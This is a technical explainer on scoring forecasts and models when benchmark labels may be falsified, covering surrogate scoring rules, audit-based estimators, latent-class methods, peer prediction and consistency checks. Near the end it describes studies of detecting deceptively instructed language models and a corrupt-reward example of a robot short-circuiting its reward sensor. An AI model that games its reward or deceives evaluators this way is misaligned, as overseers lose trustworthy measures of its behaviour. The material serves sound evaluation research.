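On many benchmarks, models give a probability instead of a yes or no. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, so lower scores are better. It is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. When labels are falsified, however, the best expected score comes from correctly predicting what the source will report, even if the report is false.

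Two forecasters who ignore the content of the questions show the problem. One always says 0.4, the true share of hits, and the other always says 0.7, the share that the office reports. Against the labels, their scores are

- forecast of 0.4: 0.7 × 0.6² + 0.3 × 0.4² = 0.30
- forecast of 0.7: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

so the honest base rate loses. Against the truth, the scores would be 0.24 and 0.33.

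Researchers often judge a model by whether it beats a base rate taken from the labels. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 settled Polymarket questions. On the more recent questions, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better), compared with about 0.216 for a constant forecast equal to the share of yes outcomes, an advantage of 0.024 to 0.033. When a market falsely settles on yes, a forecast of 5% scores 0.90 worse than it should. If 3% of the labels were false in this way, a model that forecast 5% on those questions would score 0.027 worse overall, which is about as large as the whole advantage.

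### Surrogate scoring rules

If the labels' error rates are known, an evaluator can change the scoring rule to compensate for them. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen) describes how to do this for any proper scoring rule. In an earlier paper, *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (2018), Liu and Chen borrowed the idea from research on training classifiers with noisy labels.

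Let *u* be the share of true noes that the source reports as yes, and *v* the share of true yeses that it reports as no. S(yes) and S(no) are the ordinary scores that a forecast would get if the truth were yes or no. The aim is to find replacement scores, T(yes) and T(no), that an evaluator can assign using only the label. On average, they should equal the score that the forecast would get against the truth. When the truth is yes, the label is yes with probability 1 − v and no with probability v, and similarly when the truth is no. This gives two equations:

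(1 − v) × T(yes) + v × T(no) = S(yes)

u × T(yes) + (1 − u) × T(no) = S(no)

The solution is

T(yes) = ((1 − u) × S(yes) − v × S(no)) ÷ J

T(no) = ((1 − v) × S(no) − u × S(yes)) ÷ J

where J = 1 − u − v is Youden's index for the label. If J is 0, there is no solution.

In the growth-target example, u = 0.5, v = 0 and J = 0.5, so the formulas reduce to T(yes) = S(yes) and T(no) = 2 × S(no) − S(yes). The office hides one miss for every miss it reports, so each no label has to count twice. Subtracting S(yes) cancels the score from the false yes recorded for the hidden miss.

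| Constant forecast | S(yes) | S(no) | T(no) | Average against labels | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 | −0.04 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

The corrected averages equal the scores against the true labels, and predicting the true base rate now scores best. A negative score for a single label is harmless because only the average matters.

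The correction makes scores noisier. Liu and colleagues show that the variance is proportional to 1/J², so halving J means the evaluator needs about four times as many questions for the same precision. With 1,000 questions and a J of 0.5, the 0.09 difference between the two forecasts is still about five standard errors.

### When the surrogate rule fails

Liu and colleagues' guarantee requires the label to be independent of the forecaster's information, given the truth. A constant forecast meets this condition, but a model that imitates the source of the labels doesn't.

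The same formulas can correct accuracy, by setting S to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer that agrees with a yes label then earns 1 point. On a question labelled no, answering no earns 2 points and answering yes loses 1. The reality-matching model gets 390 + 540 − 30 = 900 points, or 90%, which is its true accuracy. The label-matching model gets 630 + 540 − 30 = 1,140 points, or 114%. The correction moves its score even further above its true accuracy of 66%, and the model still ranks first.

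An evaluator who sees a score of 114% at least knows that something is wrong, but a weaker imitator can be harder to spot. A model that gave the office's answer 75% of the time would have a true accuracy of 60%, but its corrected score would be 90%, the same as the reality-matching model's.

Honest forecasters can break the condition too, because falsification clusters near the target. Suppose the office relabels all 300 narrow misses as hits and none of the 300 clear ones. A good forecaster gives every hit a probability of 0.7, every narrow miss 0.4 and every clear miss 0.1. Its true Brier score is 0.087, but its corrected score is −0.093, which is below the perfect score of 0.

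*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds an AI judge's error rates into its estimates and has an extension that lets those rates vary between groups of outputs. Using separate rates for narrow and clear results would not solve the problem in this example, because every narrow result is labelled yes, whatever happened, so J for that group is 0. No formula can recover the true outcomes from those labels, so the evaluator needs outside evidence about those questions.

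The correction also depends heavily on accurate error rates. The next table shows its results when the evaluator assumes different values for the share of misses reported as hits. The true share is 50%.

| Assumed share of misses reported as hits | Implied share of true hits | Corrected score of 0.4 | Corrected score of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 62.5% | 0.285 | 0.24 |
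| 33% | 55% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 25% | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.16 | 0.49 |

If the evaluator assumes that less than a third of misses were falsified, always forecasting the falsified base rate still scores better than the honest forecast of 0.4. Assuming too high a rate is no safer, because the best constant forecast is always the share of hits that the assumed rate implies. At an assumed rate of 60%, always forecasting 0.25 would beat the honest 0.4. The labels rule out any rate above 70% unless the office also reported some hits as misses, because such a rate would have produced more than 700 yes labels in the 1,000 cases.

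Correcting for the wrong bias has made rankings worse on real data. AI judges often favour long answers, so evaluators may adjust for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried this on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human quality scores. The human graders had also preferred longer summaries, and adjusting for length reduced success at finding the best ones from 0.52 to 0.43 over 20 articles. Success also fell from 0.58 to 0.52 on Nectar, a dataset whose reference ranking came from GPT-4, which itself rewards detail.

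An evaluator should therefore repeat the correction across the plausible range of error rates. If the top-scoring model changes within that range, the evaluator can't tell from the data which model is better.

### Numerical outcomes

Some benchmarks ask for a number, such as a growth rate, and score it against a published figure that may be wrong. Economists have studied this problem in forecasts of volatility, which measures how widely a share's returns vary. Nobody can observe a day's true variance, so researchers score forecasts against a rough substitute, or *proxy*, such as the square of that day's return.

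Patton (2011), in *Volatility forecast comparison using imperfect volatility proxies*, derived the conditions under which this ranks forecasts correctly. The proxy must be *conditionally unbiased*, which means that, given everything known when the forecast was made, its errors average zero. The scoring rule must also be what Patton calls "robust", which requires it to have the form

loss = A(f) + B(x) + C(f) × (x − f)

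where *f* is the forecast, *x* is the proxy, C decreases as f rises, and A is the function whose slope is C. The proxy and the forecast interact only through a term that is linear in x, so errors that average zero cancel out. Squared error has this form. Its expected value is

average of (x − f)² = average of (truth − f)² + variance of the noise

The noise adds the same amount to every forecast's loss, so it doesn't change the forecasts' ranking, but it makes them all look worse than they are.

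Absolute error fails the test because it is minimized by forecasting the median instead of the mean. Most daily returns are small and a few are very large, so the median squared return is much lower than the average. In a 2007 draft, Patton calculated that the forecast with the lowest absolute error would be less than half the true variance, even though the proxy is unbiased. Switching to absolute error to reduce the influence of extreme days could therefore make a bad forecast score better than a perfect one.

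Evaluators should choose the scoring rule before they see the results, because two robust rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently. Patton compared two methods of forecasting the volatility of IBM shares. One method scored slightly but not significantly better under squared error, while the other scored significantly better under another robust rule. Reschenhofer, Stark and Mangat (2020), in *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions*, criticise using only robust rules, partly because those rules can rank forecasts so differently.

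Patton mentions forecasts of true rather than announced GDP growth as another possible application. This would work if a statistical office's errors averaged zero, but one-sided falsification breaks that condition. Suppose the office overstates growth by *b* points on average, regardless of the forecast's errors, and a forecast is too high by *o* points on average. The expected squared error becomes

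average of (x − f)² = average of (truth − f)² − 2 × b × o + a constant

so falsification rewards forecasts that are too high. For example, one model has a true squared error of 1.0 and no bias, while another has a squared error of 2.0 and overestimates growth by a point on average. If the office adds 0.75 points, the second model's loss falls by 1.5, to 0.5 plus the constant, and it beats the better model. An average overstatement of just over half a point would be enough to change the order.

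Nagata and Oya (2012), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison with Biased Proxy and Related Test Statistic*, reached the same conclusion for volatility. They show that forecasts can be ranked wrongly when judged against a popular proxy based on intraday returns, because the mechanics of trading bias that proxy.

Subtracting the average overstatement from every figure works only if the office overstates all of them by the same amount. If the office raises 4.8% to 5.1% to meet a 5% target but reports other results honestly, the subtraction leaves some figures too high and the rest too low. A forecaster who knew which regions were close to their targets could then score better by predicting which figures the office would raise.

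### Estimating accuracy from an audit sample

An audit sample avoids most of these assumptions, because it reveals how a model's answers compare with the truth on a random selection of questions. The simplest way to combine it with the original labels is the *difference estimator* from survey statistics:

estimate = score against all labels + average of (truly right − agrees with label) over the audit sample

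Each term in the brackets is 1 or 0, so an audited question contributes +1, −1 or 0. For the reality-matching model, a typical audit of 200 questions would find 60 false labels. The model would have lost a point unfairly on 54 of them and gained one unfairly on 6. The correction is therefore (54 − 6) ÷ 200 = 0.24, and the estimate is 0.66 + 0.24 = 0.90. For the label-matching model, the estimate is 0.90 − 0.24 = 0.66. Unlike the surrogate rule, this method is correct on average even for a model that imitates the source.

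Prediction-powered inference (PPI) applies the same idea to many kinds of estimates, using cheap labels that often come from an AI model. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced the method. In every application in the paper, intervals calculated as if the predictions were correct missed the true value.

An estimate can be right on average and still be imprecise. In the growth-target example, the difference estimator measures the reality-matching model's accuracy with a standard error of about 0.035, compared with about 0.021 from counting the model's right answers in the audit sample. These figures ignore the reduction of about a tenth that both would get from auditing a fifth of the whole set. Using the bad labels makes the estimate worse because the correction for false labels varies a lot from one audited question to the next, while the model's true correctness varies little,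 since it is right 90% of the time.

The evaluator can give the labels less weight:

estimate = accuracy in the audit + w × (score against all labels − score against labels in the audit)

With w = 1 this is the difference estimator, and with w = 0 it ignores the original labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased, even if the cheap labels (here, the original ones) are biased. The weight that gives the most precise estimate is the covariance between "truly right" and "agrees with label", divided by the variance of "agrees with label". This weight is 0.16 for the reality-matching model and 0.40 for the label-matching one.

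| Method, with 200 audited questions | Standard error, reality-matching model | Standard error, label-matching model |
|---|---|---|
| Difference estimator (w = 1) | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Audit alone (w = 0) | 0.021 | 0.033 |
| Best weight | 0.021 | 0.032 |
| Auditing only questions labelled yes | 0.015 | 0.025 |

Even the best weight barely improves on the audit alone, but knowing where the labels are reliable helps much more. If the office never reports a hit as a miss, the evaluator can accept the 300 "no" labels and spend the whole audit on the 700 "yes" labels. For the reality-matching model, this is as good as doubling the size of a random audit. Checking a few "no" labels would still be sensible, in case the assumption is wrong.

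The difference estimator is more useful when the labels are better. If only 3% of labels were wrong and the errors were unrelated to the model's answers, the standard error for a 90% accurate model would be about 0.012, the same as if the evaluator had audited about 600 questions instead of 200. The advantage disappears when about 10% of labels are wrong. As a rule of thumb, giving the labels full weight makes sense only when they are wrong less often than the model.

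Adding more unaudited labels can't compensate for a small audit. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found PPI practical enough to use on a live product, and notes that extra labels from an AI judge reduce variance without adding bias. But the correction still comes from the audited items, so the standard error of 0.035 would remain even if the growth benchmark had a million questions.

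### Evidence from AI judges

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these estimators with an older method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, which first estimates the label's error rates and then calculates

true share = (observed share − u) ÷ J

In the growth-target example, this gives (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, the true share of hits. But dividing by a small J magnifies any mistake in the estimated rates. Chen and colleagues proved that, with large samples and an imperfect but informative judge, the correction is always less precise than PPI. In simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time, the correction's intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI with the best weight.

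They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, using two AI judges and a random 10% of the human votes. The judges were poor, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46. For three of the six judge-rival pairs, intervals based on the judge's verdicts alone never contained the true rate in 1,000 random splits of the data. Weighted PPI produced 90% intervals that were 0.27 to 0.30 wide and contained the true rate about as often as they should. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is almost useless for a rate between 0 and 1.

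The audit in these tests contained only about 41 to 49 votes. By the standard formula, those votes alone would give intervals roughly 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the judges seem to have added little, as expected with such a low J.

Estimating error rates first can still be useful. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) measures a judge's error rates on a small audited set and uses them in a statistical test with a controlled false-alarm rate. The method also shows how much the choice of judge matters.

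### How large an audit to run

When labels may be badly falsified, the safest approach is to plan the audit as if they were uninformative. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives sample sizes for PPI and shows that they reduce to the classical formulas when the cheap labels are uninformative. To estimate accuracy to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, the classical formula requires about 140 audited questions for a model that is 90% accurate and 345 for one that is 66% accurate.

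An evaluator who only needs to know which of two models is better can audit far fewer questions by sampling from those on which the models disagree. If the models' mistakes are otherwise unrelated, they disagree on about 372 of the 1,000 growth questions, and the reality-matching model is right on 306 of those. In a random sample of 30 disagreements, it would be right about 25 times, a result that would be very unlikely if the models were equally good. This shows which model is better but doesn't give either model's overall accuracy.

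Auditors may also want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Ordinary confidence intervals don't allow this, because an auditor who checks the result after every question has many chances to be misled by luck. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses *confidence sequences*, which remain valid however often the auditor looks. They rest on a theorem that a gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20 if the odds are fair or worse. An auditor can place imaginary bets that would be fair if a claim such as "the models are equally good" were true, and reject the claim if the initial $1 ever grows to $20. The risk of rejecting a true claim this way is at most 5%.

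The method bets using predictions of each true label. In one application, these predictions started with 80% confidence in the submitted label and changed as audit results came in. Bad predictions make the audit longer but don't invalidate it. Each prediction must use only earlier results, because an auditor who adjusted a bet after seeing the answer could win against a true claim.

### Choosing a method and reporting the result

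| What the evaluator knows | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At most a share e of labels is wrong | Measured score plus or minus e | Often too wide to rank models |
| The label's error rates, and that the model's errors are unrelated to the label's | Surrogate scoring rule | Wrong rates can reverse the ranking |
| The label's error rates, but the model may imitate the source | Obradović's limits | May still overlap |
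| A numerical label is noisy but right on average | Squared error or another robust rule | One-sided falsification breaks it |
| True answers for a random sample, and most labels are right | Difference estimator or PPI | Needs a truly independent audit |
| True answers for a random sample, and many labels are wrong | Audit alone, or PPI with a low weight | Needs a larger audit |

An evaluator who has neither error rates nor trusted answers cannot use any of these methods and has to rely on comparing the models or graders with each other.

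Whatever the method, the raw score against the labels should appear next to the corrected one, so that readers can see how much the correction matters. The report should also include:

- the source of the labels and the version of the data
- the assumed error rates, where they came from, and how the ranking changes across their plausible range
- the breakdown point for each important comparison
- the number of audited questions, how the auditor selected them, and each model's accuracy on them alone

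The audit-only estimate is useful because it doesn't depend on the suspect labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a guide for researchers, recommends publishing such an analysis for reference alongside PPI results. It also warns against treating a narrow interval as evidence that the predictions are accurate. If the audit-only estimate and the corrected score differ by more than chance would explain, the evaluator should check whether the audit was really random before publishing either.

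## Scoring models without a trusted reference

For some questions, nobody can feasibly establish the true answer, even for a small sample. A region may have kept only one set of accounts, or the question may concern an event twenty years away. An evaluator can still compare several sources or models with each other and check whether one model's answers are logically consistent.

### Estimating error rates from agreement

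Sources that are usually right tend to agree. *Latent-class estimation* uses this agreement to estimate how often each source is wrong, treating the true answer as a hidden ("latent") variable. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presented a widely used version for medical records, where the patient's true condition may be unknown.

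In the simplest case, each source answers yes or no and is wrong with a fixed probability *e*, whatever the truth. Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, this means that

2 × agreement − 1 = (1 − 2e₁) × (1 − 2e₂)

Three sources form three pairs, which is enough to solve for three error rates. Suppose an evaluator compares a household survey, tax records and the statistical office from the growth-target example. The survey agrees with the tax records on 74% of questions and with the office on 66%, and the tax records agree with the office on 62%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and for the survey

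(1 − 2e)² = 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64

so its error rate is 10%. The same calculation gives 20% for the tax records and 30% for the office, without anyone checking a single answer. It doesn't matter that all the office's errors are false yeses, as long as the other two sources err equally often on hits and misses.

Dawid and Skene's model drops that last restriction by giving each source separate false positive and false negative rates. The algorithm can start from the majority-vote answers. It estimates each source's error rates as if those answers were correct, uses the rates to revise the answers, and repeats until the results settle.

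Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, explain why estimating error rates without a trusted reference takes at least three sources of yes-or-no answers. With two sources, there are five unknowns (two error rates per source and the true share of yeses) but only three independent frequencies in the answers. With three sources, there are seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies.

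In one example, three radiologists looked for thickening of the lung lining in X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills. The model estimated that the radiologists missed 24%, 36% and 25% of true cases. Treating the majority opinion as the truth lowered these figures to 15%, 25% and 16%. The model's estimates were imprecise, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because only about 5% of the men had the condition.

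Two sources of labels can be enough to estimate error rates if both label two groups with different proportions of positive cases. Hui and Walter did this in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980) with two tuberculosis tests, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of infections. Among 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%.

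That is a good match, although the culture results came from the same sanatorium study and don't test the estimated false positive rates. Hui and Walter say it is reasonable to assume independent errors for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both of their tests were skin tests on the arm.

The method also requires each source's error rates to be the same in both groups. A statistical office would break this condition if it falsified more figures in regions where officials were up for promotion.

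These models are also ambiguous, because reversing every true answer and adjusting each source's error rates to match fits the data equally well. Hui and Walter choose between the two solutions by assuming that the established test has a positive J. That assumption is reasonable for a medical test, but not for an office that falsifies most of the close results.

### When sources share errors

All these calculations assume that, once the true answer is fixed, one source's mistakes are unrelated to another's. The table shows how the three-source example changes if the tax authority copies the statistical office instead of doing its own work.

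| | Independent sources | Tax authority copies the office |
|---|---|---|
| Survey and tax records agree | 74% | 66% |
| Survey and office agree | 66% | 66% |
| Tax records and office agree | 62% | 100% |
| Estimated accuracy of survey | 90% | 66% |
| Estimated accuracy of tax records | 80% | 100% |
| Estimated accuracy of office | 70% | 100% |

In the right-hand column, the survey is still right 90% of the time, while the office and the tax authority are right only 70% of the time. But the method rates the office and the tax authority as perfect because they always agree with each other. Dawid and Skene's fuller model would also rate them as perfect.

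A model under evaluation can have the same effect without collusion. Suppose the evaluator uses the survey, the office and the model as the three sources. The method correctly estimates that the reality-matching model is 90% accurate. The label-matching model agrees with the office on 90% of questions and with the survey on about 63%, so the method also estimates its accuracy at 90%, although it is really 66%. Because this model imitates the office, the method also makes the office look perfect and the survey look inaccurate.

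Walter and Irwig similarly warn that their second radiologist may have been less skilled, but that the results would look much the same if the other two shared errors. Torrance (1994) found more generally that latent-class methods underestimate the error rates of dependent observers and overestimate those of any independent observers in the group.

With three sources, the evaluator can't test whether errors are independent, because estimating the seven unknowns takes all seven observed frequencies. A fourth source leaves six frequencies to spare, so the evaluator can check whether independent errors would produce the observed answers. Walter and Irwig caution that this test may miss real dependence and that a poor fit can have other causes.

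Asking one language model the same question repeatedly doesn't produce independent judgements. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found strong correlation between repeated judgements in every condition it examined. A standard latent-class model underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings, and its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted items never contained the value calculated from human labels. Panels of different models are better but still share many errors, as Kohli found with nine judges.

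### Peer prediction

Latent-class estimation uses the answers as they are, while peer prediction is meant to elicit better ones by rewarding people based on how their answers relate to other people's.

Paying annotators simply for agreeing with each other doesn't work. Suppose 5% of messages are toxic, and a careful annotator correctly classifies 90% of the toxic messages and 90% of the rest. Two careful annotators agree on 82% of messages. Someone who marks every message "not toxic" without reading it agrees with a careful annotator on 86%, and so earns more.

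A method called correlated agreement fixes this by subtracting the agreement that would occur by chance:

score = agreement on the same question − agreement on different questions

Two careful annotators agree 82% of the time when answering the same message and 76% of the time when answering different messages, so a careful annotator scores 0.82 − 0.76 = 0.06. The lazy annotator's agreement rate is 86% in both cases, which gives a score of 0.86 − 0.86 = 0.

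If the colleague answers honestly, an annotator can't do better than to answer honestly too, because altering answers without new information can only weaken their correlation with the colleague's. Honesty is therefore an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody gains by abandoning it alone.

Other equilibria can yield higher scores, however, because the score measures shared information rather than truth. In the growth-target example, two independent surveys that are each 90% accurate would score 0.31 when paired, while two agencies that both repeat the office's false figures would score 0.42.

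Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models. Their method scores an answer by how much it helps a third model, the "expert", to predict another model's answer:

score = log P(other answer, given this answer) − log P(other answer)

Honest answers and honest expert predictions provably form an equilibrium with the highest expected payoff of any equilibrium. This requires all the models to start with the same beliefs about how answers are distributed. If their beliefs differ, an approximate version of the result holds for a large pool of models whose beliefs come from the same population.

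The test of peer prediction had copies of the same model answer questions under either honest or deceptive instructions, and measured how well the scores separated the two groups. The questions came from a pool of about 37,000 in 85 subject areas. When the answering models were 5 to 20 times the size of an ordinary AI judge, the judge's scores were worse than random guesses at telling honest answers from deceptive ones. Peer prediction still worked when the answering model was over 100 times the size of the expert.

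This result is encouraging for evaluators who have no judge as capable as the model they want to test. But the answering models in that experiment weren't trying to maximise their scores, so the theorem doesn't explain the result. The theorems also cover only a model that deceives on its own, not models that collude. An honest answer can still be false. Several models that learned the official growth figures and believe them would predict each other's answers very well, even if the figures were falsified.

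### Annotators who copy a language model

Annotators who use a chatbot can agree with each other without doing the work. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts correlated agreement to this problem. The evaluator has a language model label the questions, then compares annotators only within groups of questions that the model labeled the same way.

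Within such a group, annotators who copied the same labels would agree as often on different questions as on the same question, so they would score zero. Annotators who read the questions can still agree on details that the model missed.

Zhang and colleagues used two datasets. In one, five workers judged each of 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, four people compared two AI answers to the same prompt, for 10,461 prompts. Nobody knew which of the original annotators had cheated, so the researchers treated them all as honest and replaced some with simulated cheaters. These cheaters copied GPT-4, answered at random, or mostly gave the most common label, and each type made up as much as 20% of the crowd.

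The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen human would score higher than a randomly chosen cheater, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Simple agreement | Dawid–Skene | Correlated agreement | Conditioned on model labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensiveness | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxicity | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preference between AI answers | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

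Conditioning made a large difference only on the preference task, where it helped most with the hardest crowds. In the worst tenth of simulations, ordinary correlated agreement scored 0.43 or less, which means it ranked cheaters above honest people. The equivalent cutoff for the new method was 0.77.

These tests favoured the method because the evaluator used the same model as the cheaters. When the two models differed, the copied labels often still correlated noticeably with human answers. An evaluator who doesn't know which model people are using can repeat the calculation with several models and keep each annotator's lowest score. Labelling half the questions with the model was usually enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement.

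The main guarantee covers people who answer some questions honestly and fill in the rest without using their own judgement. Honest work earns them the highest expected score if, after conditioning, human answers are more closely related to each other than copied answers are to each other or to human answers. The data generally supported this condition when the evaluator and the cheaters used the same model. A guarantee against every strategy would require the conditioning to remove nearly all correlation involving copied answers, which it did not do. Zhang and colleagues also note that the method treats human judgement as the standard, so it could reward shared human mistakes on tasks where models are better.

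The idea should also work when the evaluator knows who is falsifying the labels. If the evaluator conditions on the statistical office's figures, two agencies that copy the office score 0 instead of 0.42. Two independent surveys still score 0.22 because they agree about which reported hits were really misses. But two surveys run by the government's opponents could also score well if they share the opposite bias.

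### Crowds with hostile members

Some people will accept lower pay to get a false answer recorded. A company might post fake reviews of a rival, or students who grade each other might agree to give high marks. Researchers have proved several guarantees for crowds in which such people collude, but these hold only under strict conditions.

*Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) extends the pairwise agreement formula to yes/no questions with colluders. At least n/2 + 2 of the *n* sources must be honest, meaning that they make independent errors, each with a fixed error rate below one half. The rest may do anything, including collude perfectly. The method then recovers every source's error rate as the number of questions grows, even if the evaluator doesn't know in advance which sources are honest. If only half the sources are honest, two different sets of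 error rates can fit the same data.

In a crowd of 100, this allows 48 colluders. An evaluator with only a handful of sources gets much less protection, and would need at least eight to guard against two colluders.

An evaluator with a small amount of trusted judgement can cope with a hostile majority of raters. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016), Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar considered an evaluator who wants to find the best items in a large collection. At least a fraction α of the raters are reliable, meaning that they make independent errors and rank items roughly as the evaluator would. The others may collude and may know how the reliable raters behave.

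Reliable raters agree with each other, so if they make up a fraction α of all raters, they form a cluster of about that size. There can be at most 1/α separate clusters that large, and the evaluator finds the right one by rating a few random items after everyone else has finished. Those ratings are essential if most raters are hostile, because the hostile raters could copy the reliable raters' pattern but attach it to the wrong items, which would make the two groups look equally consistent.

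Suppose there are as many raters as items, the evaluator wants the best share β of the items, and quality runs from 0 to 1. With 99% probability, the method selects a set of the right size whose average quality is at most ε below that of the true best set. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs

- 1 ÷ (β × α³ × ε⁴) ratings from each rater
- 1 ÷ (β × ε²) ratings from the evaluator.

The number of ratings needed from the evaluator and from each rater does not depend on the size of the crowd. But to find the best 10% of items to within 0.1 when a fifth of raters are reliable, the formulas give 1,000 ratings by the evaluator and 12.5 million by each rater. Steinhardt and colleagues say the raters' workload is probably higher than necessary. For now, the result is mainly useful for showing that the evaluator's share of the work can stay small.

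Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (2021), in *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, combined colluders with people who respond to payment. They designed peer prediction payments for which, with enough questions or people, three things hold whatever the colluders do:

- Nobody who cares about pay can gain more than a small amount ε by being the only one to stop answering honestly.
- Honest answers pay within ε of the best that such people could get together.
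- Honest answers pay strictly more than answers that ignore the question.

The payments depend on algorithms that can learn from partly corrupted data. One result for such algorithms, cited from other researchers, allows at most one corrupted participant in 900.

### Checking a forecaster for contradictions

An evaluator with only one model can check that model's answers for contradictions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed this for tasks on which people can't reliably judge the answers. In the paper's tests, a chess engine gave opposing evaluations to equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted sports records that got worse in some later years, although a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

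Probability forecasts must follow simple rules. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and growth above 6% can't be more likely than growth above 5%. The probability that two events both happen must equal the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first.

In a follow-up, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and colleagues measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from it. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that growth beat its target and a 40% chance that it didn't. A trader could sell the model a bet that pays $1 on each outcome, for 70 cents and 40 cents, and would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 whatever happened. Across the forecasters they tested, this kind of measure correlated with Brier scores on questions that had been settled. Consistency can therefore give an indication of quality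 years before the outcomes are known.

A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Removing the contradiction may also barely improve accuracy. If the model in the example changed its forecasts to 65% and 35%, the sum of its two squared errors would fall by only 0.005. That sum would still be about 0.25 if growth had beaten the target and 0.85 if it hadn't.

A model can pass every consistency check and still be badly wrong. A forecaster that always uses the office's false base rate, giving 70% to "yes" and 30% to "no", never contradicts itself on such pairs. The label-matching model could be just as consistent, because official announcements usually agree with each other. If developers start training models for consistency, the correlation between consistency and accuracy may also weaken.

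### Why agreement alone isn't enough

Every method above that estimates accuracy relies on an assumption about how several sources depend on each other, instead of on one trusted source. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that an evaluator can't avoid assumptions by collecting more answers. If the models' errors may depend on each other in any way, the share of items whose true answer is yes could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, no matter how many models are used.

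The models might produce the same mixture of answers whether the truth is yes or no, in which case their answers contain no information about the truth. The answers alone can't rule this out. Assuming that models answer yes at least as often when the truth is yes as when it is no doesn't help, because that assumption allows the two rates to be equal.

What does help is outside evidence about accuracy. Suppose the evaluator knows that a source reports at least a share *a* of true yeses as yes, and at least a share *b* of true noes as no. If *m* is the share of answers that are yes, then

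(m + b − 1) ÷ b ≤ true share of yeses ≤ m ÷ a

For the growth-target office, m is 0.7. If the evaluator knew that the office correctly reports every hit and at least half of the misses, the true share of hits would be between 40% and 70%. These limits don't require independent errors, but *a* and *b* must come from a source other than the answers.

An evaluator using several models should record which model gave each answer, not only the number of votes, because some models are more reliable than others. Chen and colleagues applied three models to toxic comments and roughly halved the width of the limits by using each model's accuracy.

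## Training on rewards that may be wrong

A developer who trains a model on suspect labels needs outside evidence, just as an evaluator does. The developer also needs to know which kinds of errors the rewards contain, because some kinds do far more damage than others.

### The corrupt reward problem

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave the problem a mathematical definition. They started from the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and receives a reward in each state. Their *corrupt reward* version has six parts:

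- a set of states
- a set of actions
- a set of possible rewards between 0 and 1
- a transition function, which gives the probability that an action leads from one state to another
- a true reward function, which gives the real value of each state
- a corruption function C, which may change the reward on its way to the agent.

The agent receives only

observed reward in state s = C(s, true reward in s)

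but its designers want it to collect as much true reward as possible. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, C turns every true reward into a 1. In the growth-target example, C turns a 1 into a 0 whenever the model correctly answers "no" to a question with a falsified label.

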